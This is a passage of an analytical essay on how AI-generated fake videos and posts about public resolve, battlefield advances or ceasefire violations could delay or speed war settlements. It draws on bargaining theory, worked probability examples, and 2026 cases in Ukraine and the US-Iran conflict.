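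Mastro and Siegel (2023) add that a state can have the resolve to continue a war but lack resilience, their term for the practical ability to do so. A genuine crowd demanding victory is evidence of resolve, but the country may still be running out of money or electricity. An observer who considers only public feeling could therefore overestimate how long the enemy will last, even if none of the evidence is fake.

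### How diluted evidence delays a settlement

Suppose A's government thinks B's public is equally likely to be resolved or irresolute, and will settle only when it is 95% sure that the public is resolved. In the earlier numerical case, a leader needs this much confidence if settling at 0.55 would bring a domestic penalty of 0.13. B's public is in fact resolved.

Each week A receives one new piece of evidence, such as a report of steady enlistment, that is 1.5 times as likely if the public is resolved as if it is not. Being 95% sure means odds of 19 to 1. If A starts at even odds, the odds after seven weeks are 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1. They pass 19 to 1 in the eighth week, and A settles.

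Suppose fakes reduce the likelihood ratio to 1.2. This would happen if the genuine sign appeared in 60% of weeks with a resolved public and 40% with an irresolute one, and fakes filled 37.5% of the remaining weeks. A would then see the sign in 75% of weeks if the public were resolved and 62.5% if it were not. At this ratio, A needs 17 weeks to become 95% sure.

| Confidence A needs before settling | Weeks at a ratio of 1.5 | Weeks at a ratio of 1.2 | Weeks at a ratio of 1.1 |
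|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| 95% | 8 | 17 | 31 |

If the war kills 1,000 people a week, the delay from eight weeks to 17 kills 9,000 more. This can happen even if A's analysts never believe a fake, because they correctly give less weight to evidence that might be fake. But the delay depends heavily on how confident A's leader must be before settling. With no domestic penalty for settling, the leader needs only 62.5% confidence, and the same dilution adds one week.

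If a government believes the fakes, it may never agree to end the war. For example, if it starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the enemy's public is resolved, and each week it sees one genuine sign of resolve and one equally strong fake sign of weariness, its estimate stays at 50%.

The calculation assumes that A sees a sign of resolve every week, which is optimistic. If A also counts weeks without a sign as evidence of weariness, it needs about 40 weeks on average without fakes and about 85 with them. Such a delay would be long compared with most wars. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) cites an average length of about 15 months, or 65 weeks, for 78 wars fought between 1816 and 1985.

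### Russian advances that never happened

Slantchev assumes that neither side can manipulate battlefield outcomes. That is still reasonable for the battles themselves, but a leader in the capital learns about most of them from reports and videos. In September 2026 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reported that Russian sources were relying increasingly on AI-generated and AI-altered videos to claim territory that Russian forces had not seized (Bern, *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*).

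In October, Russian field commanders told Putin that they had captured Dobropillya, a city in Ukraine's Donetsk region, and Putin announced its fall. Nearly three weeks later, Ukrainian forces still held their lines in the city, according to NV's summary of the Financial Times investigation. Russia's defence ministry had circulated footage of a soldier waving a flag from a ruined building. Ruslan Leviev, who heads the investigative group Conflict Intelligence Team, called the footage a fabrication because the flag suddenly seems to be attached to its pole by a different edge.

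ISW identified 35 videos from Russian units and pro-Kremlin military bloggers that were probably generated or altered with AI. In one from July, an oversized soldier with a Russian flag appears outside the village of Bilyi Kolodyaz and then vanishes. The defence ministry claimed the village a week later, while Ukraine's general staff reported that Russian forces were still 10 kilometres away. The fakes continued after the Financial Times published its findings. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka that a blogger posted on 15 November. The clip credited the 3rd Army Corps, which ISW had already linked to suspected fakes.

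Daniel Mealie of ISW thinks individual units made the videos on their own initiative. People familiar with the Kremlin told the Financial Times that Putin's demand for breakthroughs encourages commanders to invent them. Officers pass these claims up the chain of command, and headquarters then plans the next attack as if Russian troops held positions that they do not. The clearest harm described is to the Russian army's own planning, though the videos may also have persuaded outsiders that Ukraine was collapsing.

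Such reports could also delay peace. Suppose a leader thinks the enemy's army is equally likely to be weak or strong, and uses the same 60% and 40% chances of winning each battle. Five victories and five defeats would leave that estimate unchanged. But if commanders disguise three of the defeats as victories, the leader sees eight victories and two defeats and becomes 92% sure that the enemy is weak. The enemy knows the true record, so more fighting moves the two sides' expectations further apart.

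ISW assessed that the Kremlin was using fabricated battlefield reports to push maximalist demands in talks on Ukraine, according to a headline in The New Voice of Ukraine. This is a bluff if Russia's leaders know the reports are false, but closer to the error in the calculation if they believe them. The public evidence does not show which is the case, or whether any video mattered more than the written report that came with it.

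The practice predates the use of AI. Russian military bloggers have long complained about "pretty reports". Sources in Ukraine's military command told BBC News Ukraine that Russian troops mainly rely on infiltration, in which a few soldiers slip into a village to film themselves with a flag. Their unit turns to AI when even that is impossible.

The military analyst Rob Lee reported in early December that the regiment commander dismissed over such videos belonged to the Central Group of Forces, which operates around Dobropillya. If the report is true, someone above the commander found out about the lying. ISW cautioned that the dismissal could be an isolated case or part of an effort to stop the lying.

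False claims about territory are easier to expose than false claims about public feeling. If troops come under fire in a village that was reported captured, they learn that the report was wrong, but a report that enemy civilians are exhausted may go untested for months.

### Expectations of an Iranian uprising

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, President Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government. His appeal shows that he hoped for an uprising, or wanted Iran's leaders to fear one, but not that the American war plan depended on one. American intelligence agencies had already judged a change of government unlikely.

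People who expected an uprising in Iran had better evidence than AI-generated videos. Huge protests had taken place in January, only weeks earlier, and the opening strikes killed the supreme leader and many senior officials. There was also good evidence against an uprising. The government had shown that it would kill protesters in large numbers, and Iranians had not revolted when Israel bombed the country in June 2025. AI-generated clips of Iranians cheering Trump also circulated, but nothing published shows that they influenced the decision to attack.

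The evidence about Israel's expectations comes mainly from before the 2026 war. If investigators are right that an Israeli agency or its contractor ran the PRISONBREAK network, somebody in or near Israel's government thought a revolt was worth encouraging in 2025. The network appealed to people to free prisoners at Evin, and the failure of that appeal should have made its operators less confident. It is unknown whether this affected Israel's war aims the following year.

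By mid-March Trump was explaining why Iranians had not risen up, and in April Vice President JD Vance led an American delegation to talks in Islamabad (Open Magazine, *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire*, 2026). In June the two governments agreed to end the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the main shipping route out of the Persian Gulf (Global Times, *Behind gunfire and bloodshed*, 2026). China Daily's *Iran, US peace talks advance with progress* (2026) reported that four working groups would oversee the interim agreement.

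The agreement gave the two sides 60 days, with a possible extension, to reach a final deal that would limit Iran's nuclear programme and lift American sanctions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. Lifting sanctions would help the government that Trump had asked Iranians to overthrow, so by June the American negotiating position did not depend on an uprising. This fits the theory that war corrects false hopes, but it also fits a simpler account in which Washington mainly wanted nuclear limits and would have welcomed a revolt as a bonus.

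The agreement soon ran into trouble. The two countries exchanged attacks, then agreed to halt them and meet again, an American official told RFE/RL. In August a senior Iranian official said the two sides were not discussing extending the ceasefire. On 3 November another senior official, Mohsen Rezaei, said Washington had not met Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait (International Business Times' *U.S.-Iran Negotiations Hit a Snag* (2026)). Less than a week later, Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported Trump's clearest indication yet that diplomacy could prevent another escalation.

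As of 7 December 2026 the talks had stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start of the war. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran claimed to control the strait and took responsibility for attacks on ships passing through it.

American officials now say the blockade will soon force Iran to make concessions. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, says it "will only make us more determined". Either government could make its claim without believing it, and they again disagree about how much hardship Iran will bear. A fake video of Iranians fighting over bread could matter more to American policy now than one of Iranians cheering Trump, because it would support the case for waiting a few more months.

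### Allies who supply the weapons

A government may keep fighting because it expects the enemy's allies, not the enemy's own people, to tire. In the numerical case, A has a 50% chance of winning and will accept any settlement above 0.40, while a resolved B will concede up to 0.55. Suppose B depends on foreign weapons, and A would have a 70% chance of winning without them. If A is certain the supplies are about to stop while B is certain they will continue, A will accept nothing below 0.60 and B will still offer no more than 0.55, so no settlement satisfies both. If B remains certain, the two sides have no acceptable settlement whenever A is more than 75% sure that the supplies will stop.

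A forger could encourage A's belief with fake protests in the supplier's capital, or try to turn the supplier's voters against the war with fake soldiers who say they no longer want to fight. Voters in allied countries do respond to news from a war. *Losing on the Home Front* used the timing of surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan and found that battlefield casualties increased news coverage and public demand for withdrawal. Those voters were reacting to real deaths, so a fake weeping soldier from another country's army would probably have a smaller effect.

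### Winning approval for a settlement

Leaders who agree on terms may still need parliament, the army or voters in a referendum to accept them. Fakes can matter more at this stage than during the negotiations, since voters can't ask an intelligence service whether a clip of the enemy celebrating its "victory" is real. They matter most where opinion is closely divided. In Ukraine, just over half of those polled in the autumn of 2025 rejected giving up territory, so a fake would need to sway relatively few people to change which side had a majority.

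False news about the talks can also do damage. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members can pay to send each other reassuring messages. Private messages make conflict less likely to start but do not affect how long it lasts. If messages have a small chance of leaking, a leaked failure makes later members more distrustful and can prolong the conflict, while a leaked success can lead to lasting peace.

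The leaks in the model are genuine, but a forged recording of an insulting rejection could presumably have the same effect on people who believed it. In November, Qatar had to reject claims, made without AI, that its prime minister, who was mediating between Iran and the United States, had called the talks a failure.

Secret talks give forgers less material, and Mastro and Siegel offer another reason for secrecy. In their model, a state that opens negotiations makes its enemy more likely to think that the state lacks resilience and that escalation would be worthwhile. A government worried about this may wait to talk until it looks strong. Fake footage of exhausted citizens would make it look weaker and could lead it to wait longer.

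### Watching a ceasefire

A ceasefire can collapse if one side believes a fake video of a violation. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any week that the enemy seriously violates the agreement, and that a real violation always produces a video. In 20% of the other weeks, somebody posts a convincing fake. Over 100 weeks, five genuine videos and 19 fakes would appear. Only about one video in five would be genuine, so a government that retaliated after every video would usually be the side breaking the ceasefire.

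A government that ignored every video would allow real violations to continue, and the violator could call the evidence AI-generated. Monitors can help both sides avoid these mistakes if both sides trust them and let them visit the site quickly to examine a crater or question witnesses. They can do much less about a fake video of a crowd celebrating the other side's losses, because public hatred is not a violation and no inspection can show that it does not exist.

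The fighting around the Strait of Hormuz shows why agreed facts are useful. United Kingdom Maritime Trade Operations, a British organisation that publishes advisories on shipping incidents, recorded six involving tankers over three days in early December and had classified five as attacks when ABC News reported the figures. When an American F-16 went down on 4 December, the US military's preliminary finding was that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake. Baqaei mocked the Americans but did not claim that Iran had shot the plane down. Both governments therefore agreed on who was responsible, which would have been less likely if the Americans had tried to hide the error.

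### When better information would not help

Some wars last because the enemies do not trust each other. In *How Wars End*, Reiter argues that states decide whether to end a war based on information about the enemy's power and resolve, but also on fear that the enemy will break the settlement. Total victory removes that fear because the winner can occupy the defeated country or replace its government. Reiter uses this to explain why some states insist on unconditional surrender instead of a compromise.

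Powell considers misinformation a poor explanation for very long conflicts. After a few years, both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's strength and resolve, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Accurate information can even make war more likely. By August 1939 Britain better understood what Hitler wanted in eastern Europe, and its foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, saw no way to accommodate him.

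Powell traces many such wars to rapid shifts in power. Suppose A has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but everyone knows that this will rise to 80% next year. A resolved B can fight now for an expected 0.45 of the prize each year, or 4.5 over ten years. If B waits, A can demand 0.85 of the prize each year from next year onwards. Even if A gave B the whole prize this year, B would get only 0.15 in each of the next nine years, for a total of 2.35. B therefore fights, and would settle only if A could make a binding promise not to use its future strength.

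False evidence of public feeling could contribute to a problem like this. If both governments believed that B's people would revolt within a year, B's leaders would expect to become much weaker and would fear any agreement that left A free to demand more later. A would also have less reason to sign a deal with leaders it expected to fall.

The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in December that "there is no trust". He accused the Americans of betraying every negotiation by starting a war or breaking agreements. His complaint fits a commitment problem well. After nine months of war the two governments have learned a lot about each other, and a better estimate of Iranian public opinion would not assure Tehran that the bombing is over. But Araghchi also had an incentive to blame Washington for the impasse.

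Distrust cannot explain every war either. Fearon points out in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that if the only cause were a commitment problem, where the sides cannot trust each other to keep a deal, fighting would end only when one side won or something such as outside intervention made an agreement enforceable. But most interstate wars, and perhaps a third of civil wars, end in negotiated settlements.

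Leaders may also fight on to save themselves. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued that some leaders expect to lose office, and perhaps their freedom or lives, after even a modest defeat, so they have little to lose by gambling on victory. Prorok found that in civil wars between 1980 and 2010, leaders responsible for the war were less likely than other leaders to end it or make concessions, and more likely to be punished if it went badly. If the punishment for settling is severe enough, no evidence about the enemy public's resolve will change a leader's decision.

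The three explanations imply different remedies. If misjudged resolve is prolonging a war, good evidence about the enemy public should change a government's demands. If distrust is the problem, inspections or outside guarantees should matter more. If leaders fear punishment, replacing them should help, and Weisiger found that new leaders with no political ties to the leader in power when the war began were more likely to end it. Iran's new supreme leader is a poor example of this because he is his predecessor's son.

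### When fabricated weariness could shorten a war

Fake evidence that a population is tired could shorten a war if the population's own leaders believed it. Leaders often misjudge their own public. Suppose A's leader expects a penalty of 0.13 for settling, and fake posts and survey responses then suggest that voters would welcome peace. If the expected penalty falls to 0.03, the leader will settle when 70% sure that B's public is resolved, instead of 95%. If each week's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.2, the leader will reach that point in five weeks instead of 17. But the voters have not changed their minds, and they may punish the leader for a settlement they consider a surrender.

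Some governments refuse to talk because they expect the enemy to reject anything reasonable. A fake clip of a peace march in the enemy's country could also persuade such a government to make a first offer, on terms the enemy would have accepted all along. But if the clip leads the government to expect the enemy to accept much worse terms, the government will probably raise its demands, as in the numerical case, and the war could last longer.

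If B's public really is irresolute, false evidence of weariness can lead A to the correct conclusion. A demands 0.80, B concedes, and the war ends sooner than if A had spent months trying to gauge B's resolve. B's people get worse terms than they might have if they had hidden their exhaustion for longer.

Some theorists have suggested that a state might deliberately appear weak so that its opponent puts less effort into the war. Mastro and Siegel think governments mainly worry that an enemy who sees weakness will escalate. A forger who wanted peace would therefore take a considerable risk by making either side look exhausted.
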